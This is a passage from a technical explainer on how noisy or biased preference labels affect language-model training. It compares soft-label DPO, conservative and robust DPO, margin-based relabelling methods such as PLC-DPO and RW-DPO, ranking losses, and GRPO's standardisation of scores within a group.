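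In the paper's language-model experiments, another language model supplied the soft labels. Geometric averaging consistently improved on the baselines, most of all when most labels were only moderately confident. The researchers also used a larger β than for DPO to make up for the smaller gradients. This largely restores the usual influence of confident pairs but leaves near-ties with very little, so the loss gradually reduces a pair's weight as its label approaches a tie.

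Kim and colleagues compared soft labels with DPO on two datasets, using GPT-4 to score the trained models from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench.

| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

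The gains on UltraFeedback are small enough to be noise. They are larger on the Reddit data, where DPO made the 7B model worse and soft labels made it better. Kim and colleagues suggest that human preferences are noisier, which would make information about the gap more valuable. But they sampled Reddit pairs evenly across score differences, and they cite earlier work in which training only on large differences gave better models. Filtering out pairs with small differences may therefore have helped DPO more than changing the loss, but they didn't include DPO with such a filter in the comparison.

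On RewardBench, soft labels raised the 7B model's average accuracy from 73.0% to 75.6%. Accuracy on the safety questions fell from 73.7% to 71.1%.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* changes the weights in the opposite direction. It estimates each pair's gap with a separate reward model, then gives more weight to pairs with small gaps and less to pairs with large ones. This should help when the small gaps are real and the model has already learned the easy cases. When the gaps are below the noise floor, this weighting gives arbitrary labels more influence. A developer should therefore measure the noise floor before choosing whether to raise or lower the weight on close pairs.

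### The gap is noisy too

All these methods compute the gap from the same scores that produced the label, so noise that flips the label also produces the gap. If that gap is wide, the mislabeled pair gets a confident soft label, a large weight and a place in the filtered dataset.

As explained in the section on flip rates, the true gap behind an observed gap g averages R·g, so the natural correction is to use R·g in the loss. With R = 0.5 and γ = 1, an observed gap of 0.8 then gives a soft label of σ(0.4) = 0.60 instead of σ(0.8) = 0.69. If R is the same for every prompt, a developer who tunes γ on held-out pairs makes this correction without intending to, because halving γ has the same effect as halving every gap. Multiplying every gap by the same R also doesn't change which pairs remain after filtering out a fixed share with the smallest gaps.

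The correction becomes useful when R varies between prompts. Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, so its variance is 0.09. Eight answers to a question about the capital of France have scores with a variance of 0.10, and eight explanations of why bread rises have scores with a variance of 0.45. Since R is one minus the noise variance divided by the score variance, it is 0.1 for the capital question and 0.8 for the bread question. The table shows the effect on a pair with an observed gap of 0.8.

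| Prompt | R | Expected true gap | Chance that the label is wrong | Soft label, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.1 | 0.08 | 28% | 0.52 |
| Why bread rises | 0.8 | 0.64 | 5% | 0.65 |

To keep only pairs with at most a 20% chance of a wrong label, the developer would have to drop pairs with an observed gap below 1.13 on the capital question, but only those below 0.40 on the bread question.

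Eight scores give only a rough estimate of R. Their variance has a standard error of about half its value, so the variance of 0.45 could easily have come out as 0.25 or 0.65. It is safer to average the variance over prompts of the same kind, such as short factual questions, and use one R for each kind.

Scoring the responses again reduces the noise in both the label and the gap. Suppose R = 0.5 and the developer scores both responses in every pair a second time, with independent noise. Keeping only the pairs whose new scores agree with the original label leaves two-thirds of the pairs, with 12.5% of their labels flipped. Keeping the two-thirds with the largest original gaps leaves 16.7% flipped. Averaging the two rounds of scores, relabelling the pairs and keeping the two-thirds with the largest average gaps leaves about 10%. Averaging is better than an agreement check here because it uses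 the sizes of both gaps. For best-versus-worst pairs, though, a soft label or weight should use only the new scores, because of the winner's curse.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* averaged 25 judge scores for each checklist item, which took 92 hours on a machine with eight processors, compared with 32 hours for three scores. Three scores worked about as well as 25 on two of three benchmarks. On the third, which includes more ambiguous requirements, using fewer than 25 scores gave less consistent gains. We would expect this if extra scores mainly help with close comparisons, although differences between training runs may account for some of the pattern.

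A second score from a different judge can also reveal some of the labels that bias has flipped. In the earlier example, where a judge adds 1.5 points to the longer response, 64% of labels are wrong when the worse response is longer. If the developer keeps only the pairs on which an equally noisy judge without the bias agrees with the first judge, the share of wrong labels falls to 36%.

Filtering by agreement between judges doesn't make the dataset unbiased, though. Suppose the longer response is better in half of the pairs, but the biased judge favours it in 80% of them. The filter removes many wrong labels, but 76% of the remaining labels still favour the longer response, because the judges agree more often when it really is better. If the developer knows which judge is unbiased, it is better to use that judge's labels for all the pairs, because only half of those labels favour the longer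 response.

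## Losses designed to withstand wrong labels

Many preference datasets contain labels but no scores, so a developer can't filter or weight pairs by the gap between their scores. The developer can instead change the loss so that wrong labels do less harm. The earliest losses of this kind assume that every label is equally likely to be flipped. Newer ones use the model being trained to guess which labels are wrong.

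### Assuming one flip rate

The simplest change is label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO. If the developer believes that a share ε of the labels is flipped, the loss treats every label as right with probability 1 − ε:

cDPO loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(z) − ε · log σ(−z).

This is the soft-label loss from the previous section with the same soft label on every pair. Its pull on a pair is σ(−z) − ε, which falls to zero when σ(z) = 1 − ε. The best margin is therefore

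z = log((1 − ε) / ε),

or 1.39 at a flip rate of 20%. A single label can no longer push a margin towards infinity.

However, cDPO shrinks the margin further instead of undoing the effect of the flips. In the earlier example, randomly flipping 20% of the labels turned a clean preference of 90% into 74% and lowered DPO's best margin from 2.20 to 1.05. cDPO smooths the 74% as if it came from clean labels, which lowers the share to 64% and the best margin to 0.59.

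Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a loss that corrects for the flips instead. Writing L(z) for the ordinary DPO loss, −log σ(z), their robust DPO, or rDPO, uses

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) · L(z) − ε · L(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why this works, let z be the margin in the direction of the clean label. With probability 1 − ε the dataset records that label, and the loss is the one above. With probability ε the dataset records the opposite label, which swaps L(z) and L(−z). The average loss is

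{ [(1 − ε)² − ε²] · L(z) + [ε(1 − ε) − (1 − ε)ε] · L(−z) } / (1 − 2ε) = L(z),

because the first square bracket equals 1 − 2ε and the second equals zero. On average, then, the rDPO loss on noisy labels equals the DPO loss on clean ones at every margin. In the example above, it restores the best margin of 2.20.

That guarantee concerns an average over many labels, and most pairs have only one. Since L(−z) = L(z) + z, both losses reduce to the DPO loss plus a multiple of the margin:

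cDPO loss = L(z) + ε · z

rDPO loss = L(z) − [ε / (1 − 2ε)] · z.

rDPO rewards large margins, whereas cDPO penalises them. For a pair with margin z and flip rate ε, the gradient of rDPO's loss with respect to the margin has magnitude σ(−z) + ε / (1 − 2ε), which never falls below one third at a flip rate of 20%. DPO's gradient shrinks towards zero as the model fits a label, but rDPO's keeps increasing the margin however large it already is, and its loss has no lower limit. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO also pushes the model harder than DPO in the wrong direction when a label is flipped. rDPO relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones, which no longer helps once the model memorises individual labels.

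There is a third way to use a known flip rate, which is to calculate the probability of the recorded label, flips included, and minimise

−log[(1 − ε) · σ(z) + ε · σ(−z)].

Copas studied this noise-aware likelihood for ordinary classification in 1988. It also restores the margin of 2.20 when there are many labels per pair, but its gradient is small both on pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts and on pairs the model already fits. The table compares the losses at a flip rate of 20% and a clean preference of 90%.

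| Loss | Pull at z = −2 | Pull at z = 0 | Pull at z = 2 | Best margin, many labels | Best margin, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.05 | infinite |
| cDPO | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| rDPO | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 2.20 | infinite |
| Noise-aware likelihood | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 2.20 | infinite |

Correcting the loss doesn't replace the information that the flips destroyed. For a model whose log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, the same factor as in the section on flip rates.

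In their main experiment, GPT-2 Large had to write positive continuations of film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true scores, and the researchers flipped 40% of 10,000 training labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the model's reviews averaged 0.99 with rDPO, the same as with DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, DPO averaged 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. The conditions were nearly ideal for rDPO because the flips were random, the loss used the true flip rate, and the researchers had removed every pair with a score gap of 0.1 or less.

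Label smoothing did help when Chowdhury and colleagues trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning. The average score was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the debiased loss. Smoothing may be safer there because the language model learns from the reward model's scores, and shrinking them all by a similar factor leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

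### When the assumed rate is wrong

A real developer has to guess ε. Suppose the actual rate is ε, the developer enters e, and p is the clean preference for the better response. With many labels per pair, the rDPO margin settles where

σ(z) = ½ + (p − ½) · (1 − 2ε) / (1 − 2e).

If the actual and guessed error rates are both below one half, a wrong guess doesn't change the sign of the margin. A guess that is too low leaves some of the shrinkage in place. With p = 0.9, an actual rate of 20% and a guess of 10%, the margin settles at 1.39 instead of 2.20. A guess that is too high is more dangerous. With an actual rate of 10% and a guess of 20%, the margin would have to correspond to a probability of 1.03, which is impossible, so it grows without limit even with unlimited labels.

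The same thing happens within a dataset when flipped labels are concentrated among near-ties. Suppose half of the pairs are clear, with a clean preference of 90% and no flipped labels. The other half are close, with a clean preference of 60% and 40% of labels flipped. The average flip rate is 20%. If rDPO uses that rate, it has no finite best margin on the clear pairs, which needed no correction. On the close pairs, its best margin is 0.13 instead of the correct 0.41.

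A developer can also count the same noise twice. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for some labels that favour the worse response, 33.6% of them in the simulation mentioned earlier. A developer who entered that figure as the flip rate would correct for noise that plain DPO already handles. Every pair with a preference above about 66% would then lose its finite margin. For rDPO, ε should count only errors beyond those that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Repeated scoring alone can't separate the two kinds of error.

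Even with well-chosen settings, rDPO can improve the size of a model's estimated weights without improving their direction. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* compared several losses in simulations of a linear model, choosing each loss's settings with clean validation labels. It measured relative error, the distance between the estimated and true feature weights divided by the length of the true ones. Averaged over random flip rates of 10–40%, rDPO reduced relative error from 0.63 to 0.41. But the direction of the estimated weights, which determines how the model orders responses, was off by 22 degrees with or without rDPO. The flips had mainly shrunk the margins, and rDPO mainly enlarged them again. When there were no flips, rDPO increased the relative error from 0.16 to 0.45.

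### Reweighting and filtering the dataset

Two other methods try to reduce the influence of unreliable pairs. Dr. DPO applies distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for datasets somewhat different from the one it trains on. It changes how much each pair counts, but one setting controls this for the whole dataset. ROPO learns a weight for each pair while limiting how much of the data it can remove. It gradually filters out suspicious pairs, though it can't reverse their labels, and uses a noise-tolerant loss on the rest.

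*PLC-DPO* compared ROPO and Dr. DPO with DPO trained on the same data. On the original UltraFeedback labels, ROPO won 59.6% of comparisons against DPO and Dr. DPO won 50.2%, averaged over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven sets of prompts. ROPO did much worse on Nectar, a dataset the researchers consider fairly clean. With Qwen2.5-7B, it won only 26% of comparisons on the original labels, 57% when the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, and 69% when they flipped 30%. Part of that rise came from DPO getting worse, since it was trained on the same flipped labels. Still, ROPO's heavy loss on the original labels suggests that its filter removed pairs the model needed.

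The same comparison includes a method called rDPO, which averaged 55.5% over all the datasets. This may not be the debiased loss, because the paper cites work on response length as the source of rDPO rather than the work of Chowdhury and colleagues.

### Judging each label by its margin

PLC-DPO decides how to treat each pair from the model's current margin. It uses ordinary DPO for the first 7% of training, because the margins are uninformative at the start. After that it standardises each margin by subtracting a running average of recent margins and dividing by their standard deviation. We call the result u. The method then computes a score for each of three states:

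clean: log a + u / 0.55

flipped: log b − u / 0.55

tied: log c − |u| / 1.15

where a, b and c are fixed starting weights. It converts the scores into shares that sum to 1. The clean share multiplies the loss for the recorded label, and the flipped share multiplies the loss for the opposite label. The tied share multiplies log(1 + e^|z|), which pulls the margin towards zero from either side.

PLC-DPO then mixes this corrected loss with ordinary DPO. The corrected loss makes up at most 85% of the mixture, and none of it when the three shares are equal. For a pair with u = −1 and equal starting weights, the shares are about 2% clean, 91% flipped and 6% tied, and about 70% of the final loss comes from the reversed label. The method treats u as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, so the model can't lower its loss on a pair just by changing the pair's classification.

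Because PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin, it can treat a pair as probably flipped even when the model agrees with its label. For example, if the average margin is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a pair with a margin of 0.1 is treated this way because its u is −1.

RW-DPO starts from the noise-aware likelihood but gives every pair its own flip rate, 1 − w. The probability of the recorded label becomes

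w · σ(z) + (1 − w) · σ(−z).

At w = 1, the loss is ordinary DPO. At w = ½, the probability is one half at any margin, so the pair does not affect the model, and at w = 0 the loss trains on the reversed label. If w could vary freely for each pair, the model could fit any labels, so RW-DPO penalizes lowering w. The penalty is zero at w = 1 and grows as w falls, but it eventually levels off, so the penalty for fully reversing a label is finite.

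Training alternates between updating the pairs' weights and updating the model. RW-DPO also divides margins by a measure of their spread, but it doesn't subtract the average. A pair therefore keeps its full weight whenever the model agrees with the label. In the main language-model runs, a pair also kept its full weight under mild disagreement, down to a standardised margin of −0.85. Under the paper's update formula, a pair's weight, w, settles at about 0.90 when the standardised margin is −1 and at 0.64 when it is −2. If the raw margin is still near zero, a weight of 0.64 leaves the pair with 28% of its usual pull on the model. At these settings w can't fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO weakened the pull of suspicious pairs in those runs but never reversed it.

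### Predicting flips from features

*When Human Preferences Flip* also uses the noise-aware likelihood with a separate flip rate for each pair, but it predicts the rate from features of the pair. Its method, FA-DPO, predicts the rate with a logistic regression on the average length, log-probability and implicit reward of the two responses, the differences between their lengths and log-probabilities, and the size of their implicit reward margin. After a warm-up period, it alternates between fitting this regression and training the language model. A pair with a predicted flip rate of one half has no effect on the language model, and a pair with a higher rate trains the model to prefer the response labeled as worse.

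The paper proves that, if the predicted flip rates are correct, the loss on noisy labels has the same minimum as the original loss on clean labels. That is a strong condition because the method has to estimate the flip rates from the same labels it is meant to correct.

The choice of features also limits the kinds of noise FA-DPO can describe. The regression uses the absolute difference in length, so its prediction is the same whichever response is longer. But in the earlier example of a judge that adds 1.5 points for length, 4% of labels flip when the better response is longer and 64% when the worse one is. If the two cases are equally common and otherwise similar, FA-DPO can at best predict the average, 34%, for both.

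A developer could give the regression a feature that records whether the chosen response is the longer one. But if the longer response wins 60% of comparisons, readers may really prefer longer answers, or the judge may be flipping labels in favour of longer ones. Both explanations can produce identical labels, so choosing between them requires either an assumption about people's preferences or some labels without the bias.

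### A shared benchmark

In the experiment described earlier, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* compared five losses using the setup and evaluation code from *PLC-DPO*. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback for two epochs, with three seeds per setting, and measured win rates against DPO trained on the original labels. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. The last column shows average preference accuracy on clean held-out labels at flip rates of 10–30%.

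| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Mean win rate, 10–30% | Mean accuracy, 10–30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 40.7% | 65.2% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 45.3% | 64.6% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 62.4% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 54.1% | 63.0% |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO are about 13 points ahead of DPO on average, far more than the variation between seeds. The 0.1-point difference between the two methods is well within the noise, since its standard error is about 0.8 points given the spread across seeds. At a flip rate of 30%, RW-DPO looks better by 1.1 points, but its three runs had a standard deviation of 2.9.

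The order of the first three losses fits their formulas, as the one that penalises large margins did worst and the one that rewards them did best. But after one epoch, the three were within 1.4 points of one another at every flip rate, probably because β was only 0.01. With so small a β, even a change of 20 in the log-ratio gives a margin of just 0.2, so each pair's weight in the gradient stays close to its starting value. The gradients of the three losses then differ mainly by a constant factor, which the Adam optimiser largely removes. The gaps between their results widen in the second epoch, as the margins grow.

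PLC-DPO and RW-DPO also needed the second epoch to become robust. After one epoch, PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 48.5% with no flips to 32.6% with 30% flipped, and RW-DPO's fell from 48.8% to 31.6%. Plain DPO started lower and fell less, from 37.8% to 26.4%. A method that relies on the model's margins can't help much until those margins are informative. The number of updates probably matters more than the number of epochs. In *PLC-DPO*, after one epoch on about three times as many pairs, the method beat clean-label DPO on a set of 80 prompts at every flip rate up to 30%.

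cDPO had the lowest win rate but the highest preference accuracy. At a flip rate of 30%, its accuracy was 66.9%, as good as DPO's with no flips. When the flip rate rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell by 3.0 points with PLC-DPO and 3.9 points with RW-DPO, compared with 1.4 points with DPO. So the wrong labels affected PLC-DPO and RW-DPO even though their win rates stayed level. A developer who wants to use the trained model's margins to rank responses would have done better with cDPO.

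### Why the methods also beat DPO on the original labels

When no extra labels were flipped, PLC-DPO beat DPO by 3.8 points and RW-DPO beat it by 2.8. Both gains are probably real, since the standard deviations were 1.1 points or less, though there were only three seeds. The obvious explanation is that UltraFeedback already contains wrong labels, which the methods correct. A reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a held-out sample.

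Results on other datasets only partly support this. *PLC-DPO* reports an average win rate of about 50% against DPO on Nectar and on another fairly clean dataset, as we would expect if they had few errors to fix. But the method won 74% of comparisons on HH-Golden, where strong new answers replace the original chosen responses to Anthropic's prompts. The chosen response there should nearly always be better, so corrected labels can hardly explain the largest gain.

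The two methods also distributed their corrections very differently in the shared benchmark. At flip rates of 10–30%, between 26% and 51% of RW-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs. PLC-DPO's final corrections were about equally large on flipped and unflipped pairs. RW-DPO should have had a clear advantage if the win rate had risen because of finding the flips.

At least part of the gain more likely comes from both methods letting the model move further in the direction it has already learned. They weaken or reverse the pairs that pull against that direction, whether or not their labels are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* notes that reducing the weight of contradicted pairs makes the margins larger at the next fit. On the original labels, one epoch with either method gave a win rate of about 48.5% against DPO trained for two epochs, so it nearly matched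 twice as much ordinary training. DPO was still improving in its second epoch, so a fair test would include DPO with more epochs, or with a learning rate tuned for the best win rate on clean labels.

*PLC-DPO* tested its components with one epoch of training on the original labels. The full method had an average win rate of 59.0% against DPO over four sets of prompts. Reducing the weight of uncertain pairs without reversing any gave 53.4%, and removing only the flipped state gave 51.6%. Reversing pairs seems to matter a great deal for PLC-DPO, although RW-DPO did just as well in the shared benchmark without it. Removing the tied state lowered the average by only 1.4 points, which is too small to interpret from single runs, since PLC-DPO's win rate on the 80-prompt set alone had a standard deviation of 7 points across three seeds.

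The choice of judge may also account for some of the gain. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the same outputs from a 7-billion-parameter model on those 80 prompts. Claude chose PLC-DPO over DPO 61% of the time, compared with 77% for the reward model. On 200 prompts from AlpacaEval 2, Claude chose PLC-DPO over DPO 57% of the time and ROPO over DPO almost equally often. PLC-DPO appears to improve the outputs, but by less than the reward model's choices suggest.

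### The risk that a model confirms its own errors

The main objection to these methods is that they use the model's own predictions to judge the labels it is learning from. If the model learns something false early on, correct labels will contradict it. The method will then give those labels less weight, which reinforces the error.

This could happen with a judge that favours length. In the earlier example, 64% of labels are wrong when the worse response is longer. A model that has learned to prefer long responses agrees with those labels and disagrees with the other 36%, which are correct. Suppose RW-DPO lowers the weights of the correct labels to 0.64, leaving them with 28% of their usual influence. The ratio of wrong to correct labels, weighted by influence, then changes from 64:36 to about 64:10. PLC-DPO can even reverse the correct labels, so that they also teach the model to prefer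 length.

*PLC-DPO* includes several checks for this problem. One check, with 20% of labels flipped, extended the period of ordinary DPO from 7% to 30% of training. The method still separated flipped from unflipped pairs about as well as before, and its average win rate on three sets of prompts rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. Another check found that the first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction, so the method corrects little while the margins are least reliable. These results are good evidence that random errors in the first steps don't send training in the wrong direction.

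These experiments provide much less evidence about systematic noise, because the planted flips were random and gave the model no false pattern to learn. With a biased judge, a longer warm-up gives the model more time to learn the bias. The flip weights in *PLC-DPO* also predict a reward model's disagreement with the labels, but the two models may share a bias. The paper cites the same work for that reward model as for the one that judged its win rates. It also acknowledges that margins may be misleading when the trained model and the reference model share systematic errors.

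The theory behind RW-DPO has a similar gap. In a linear model with strong enough preferences, the method recovers the correct direction and weights even when a fixed share of labels is flipped. But the proof assumes that the initial DPO fit points in nearly the right direction. This should hold when flips are random and the features are distributed symmetrically, but it may not when flips depend on the features, even if such flips are rare.

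Suppose accuracy should decide every comparison, but a judge also gives some credit for length. The judge then picks the wrong response whenever the more accurate one is much shorter and only slightly more accurate. If this happens in 10% of pairs, the flip rate is low, yet every label follows one consistent rule. A model that learns this rule fits every label, so RW-DPO leaves every weight at 1. No other method could find the errors from these labels and margins alone, because people who really value length would produce the same dataset.

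The earlier simulations, in which flips depended on an irrelevant, skewed feature, give some idea of what happens in less extreme cases. The table compares the error in the direction each method learned.

| Flip rate | Clean labels | DPO | rDPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9° | 16° | 16° | 14° |
| 20% | 9° | 24° | 24° | 22° |
| 30% | 9° | 37° | 37° | 36° |
| 40% | 9° | 58° | 58° | 59° |

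RW-DPO didn't make the bias noticeably worse, which counts against the strongest version of the objection. But it removed only a small part of the bias at flip rates of 10% and 20%, and almost none at higher rates. The researchers also chose its settings using clean validation labels, which a developer with a biased judge may not have. In the length-dependent experiment on Pythia described earlier, a model trained with a loss designed for noisy labels still had accuracy below 50%.

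Before relying on one of these methods, a developer can test it by reversing some correct labels so that the errors all favour the same feature. For example, the developer could take pairs in which trusted labels favour the shorter response and reverse some of those labels. If the method gives the remaining correct labels less weight than the reversed ones, the model has learned the bias, and that bias is affecting how the data is weighted.

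## Rankings of several responses and scores standardised within a group

UltraFeedback has four scored responses to each prompt, and a training method that keeps only one pair discards the other two. A developer can instead train on the whole ranking, or use reinforcement learning on the scores. Both approaches use each score in several comparisons, so a single bad score can do more damage.

### The Plackett–Luce likelihood

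The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. It fills the places from the top, and at each place it picks one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to e raised to its quality. If r₁ is the quality of the response in first place and r_K that of the response in last place, then

P(ranking) = product over j = 1, …, K − 1 of e^(r_j) / [e^(r_j) + e^(r_(j+1)) + … + e^(r_K)].

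With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. A developer can replace each r with DPO's implicit reward because the unknown term β log Z(x) is the same for every response and cancels again.

Suppose four explanations of why bread rises have true qualities of 8.2, 8.1, 8.0 and 7.9, and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the judge scores the worst explanation 0.4 too high and the others correctly, the worst one ranks first and three of the six pairwise comparisons are wrong. If the judge had scored it separately for each pair, that one error would have flipped at most one label.

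Errors within a ranking are therefore correlated. Suppose s = 1 and one response is a point worse than each of two others. Its comparison with each of them has a 24% chance of flipping. Both comparisons flip 6% of the time if responses are scored afresh for each pair, but 11% of the time if each response is scored only once. A ranking of eight responses contains 28 comparisons but only eight independent errors, so it averages out much less noise than 28 separately scored pairs would.

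Misplacing one response also changes the updates for other responses. At the first training step, when every implicit reward is 0, the Plackett–Luce loss pushes the log-probabilities of four ranked responses with weights of 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, from first place to last. In the example, the worst explanation gets 0.75 instead of −1.08. The third-best explanation, which the judge scored correctly, drops to last place, so its weight goes from −0.08 to −1.08. As with DPO, these weights are the same whether the scores span 0.3 points or 5.

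### Longer rankings under noise

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) measured how noise affects rankings of different lengths. Its method ranks pairs of responses, rather than individual responses, by how strong the preference in each pair seems to be. Each pair also has its own preference label. The method then fits a Plackett–Luce model in which a pair's strength is the reward gap between its two responses. An extra item with a strength of zero always comes last, which trains the reward model to score each chosen response above its rejected one.

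In one experiment, reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B were trained on MultiPref, a dataset with four human judgments per pair, and agreement among the four people served as the measure of preference strength. Over 30 seeds, models trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss scored 52.6% on RewardBench 2, while those trained on rankings averaging 4.6 pairs scored 55.6%. With these fairly clean measures of strength, longer rankings did better than shorter ones.

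Noise in the preference strengths reversed that order. When the researchers shuffled half of the strengths among pairs and left the preference labels unchanged, longer rankings did worse than the Bradley–Terry loss, while rankings of two held up much better. With entirely random strengths, rankings of two scored 47.7%, and rankings of four scored much lower.

The number of comparisons may explain this. A ranking of two pairs contains two preference labels and one ordering by strength. A ranking of four pairs contains four labels and six orderings, and one wrong strength affects three of the six. The orderings, which are the noisy part of the data, therefore make up more of the loss as rankings grow. The same count applies to rankings of responses, but the experiment is only indirect evidence about them, because a wrong score for a response also changes which response the model learns to prefer.

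### How GRPO standardises scores

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method of reinforcement learning for language models. The model being trained writes a group of G responses to a prompt, and a scorer gives each one a score, usually called a reward in this setting. GRPO turns each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant).

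Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Clipping limits how far one update can go. Subtracting the group's mean score removes any noise the whole group shares, such as when a judge scores every response too generously. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the scores for all prompts on one scale, whether their spread comes from quality or from noise.

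The table shows two groups of eight responses, scored from 0 to 1 by a judge whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. The responses in one group explain why bread rises, and they differ in quality. Those in the other group answer a question about the capital of France and are equally good, so their scores differ only because of noise.

| Bread: score | Bread: advantage | Capital: score | Capital: advantage |
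|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.40 | −0.5 | 0.79 | −0.5 |
| 0.40 | −0.5 | 0.78 | −1.0 |
| 0.20 | −1.5 | 0.77 | −1.5 |

The scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 in the first group and 0.02 in the second, but the advantages have a standard deviation of 1 in both. A correct answer of "Paris" that scores low by chance gets the same downward push as the worst explanation of bread. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that the squared advantages in a group sum to G − 1, here 7, however much the scores vary, as long as they are not all equal and the added constant is negligible.

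Standardising whole-number scores within a group can greatly magnify small differences. If a judge gives seven responses an 8 and one a 9, the response scored 9 gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35. A group with one correct solution and seven failures would get the same advantages.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also makes the noise in each update larger when the group's scores are less spread out. Noise of 0.02 becomes 0.1 in the bread group and 1 in the capital group, so its variance is 100 times as large in the capital group. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of GRPO's gradient that also grows in inverse proportion to the variance of a prompt's scores.

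*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that standardising the scores in a group of two keeps only the sign of their difference. The two advantages are about 0.7 and −0.7 however far apart the scores are, so GRPO discards the size of the gap, as a preference label does.

The problem is smaller when rewards are 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. In a group of eight with at least one of each, the standard deviation is always between 0.35 and 0.53, so dividing by it changes the relative size of updates by at most a factor of 1.5. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. But if all eight answers are wrong and the checker passes one by mistake, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47.

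### Changing or removing the division

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three methods by how they treat the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to training. Developers can also divide by the spread of the whole batch, or set a minimum for the divisor. The table applies these options to the two groups, and its last column compares the sums of squared advantages.

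| Treatment | Largest advantage, bread | Largest advantage, capital | Capital group's total, relative to bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's spread (GRPO) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 100% |
| No division | 0.4 | 0.03 | 1% |
| Divide by a batch-wide spread of 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 1% |
| Skip groups with a spread below 0.03 | 2.0 | none | 0% |
| Divide by at least 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 4% |

Dropping the division by the group's standard deviation is the simplest option and needs no estimate of the noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, dropped it because it amplifies the noise in a reward model's continuous scores. Their method beat GRPO, but it also rewarded varied responses, so the comparison doesn't show how much dropping the division helped.

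Without division by the group's spread, prompts with small but real differences in score count for little. If a judge's scores for one kind of prompt have a spread of 0.02 and noise of only 0.002, the differences are reliable but will have little effect on training. Rare successes lose influence too. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when only one response in the group is right, dropping the division shrinks the advantages nearly threefold for groups of 8 and up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128. A higher learning rate can't fully restore their influence, because advantages shrink only twofold in groups where half the answers are right. Dividing by the spread of the whole batch corrects the overall scale but leaves the same imbalance between prompts.

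Skipping groups works well for rewards of 0 or 1, where groups with no spread contribute nothing anyway. With continuous scores, noise nearly always produces some spread, so the developer has to choose a minimum standard deviation for a group to be kept. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.02, a threshold of 0.03 removes 97% of groups of eight equal responses. It also removes about two-thirds of the groups in which true quality varies as much as the noise does (R = 0.5). The work of generating and scoring the removed responses is wasted, and the groups that pass still get full-sized updates.

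A minimum spread avoids the sharp cut-off. It leaves the bread group unchanged and divides the capital group's advantages by five. It also shrinks real differences whenever the spread is below the minimum, so the developer should base the minimum on repeated scores. The constant already in GRPO's formula is usually too small to have this effect. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) lists a value of one millionth, which is negligible next to a spread of 0.02.

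### Fresh samples and consistent bias

DPO trains on the same wrong labels in every epoch. GRPO generates and scores new responses each time it returns to a prompt, so independent noise pushes the model in different directions from one visit to the next. The noise still makes each update less precise, but its average effect shrinks as training continues.

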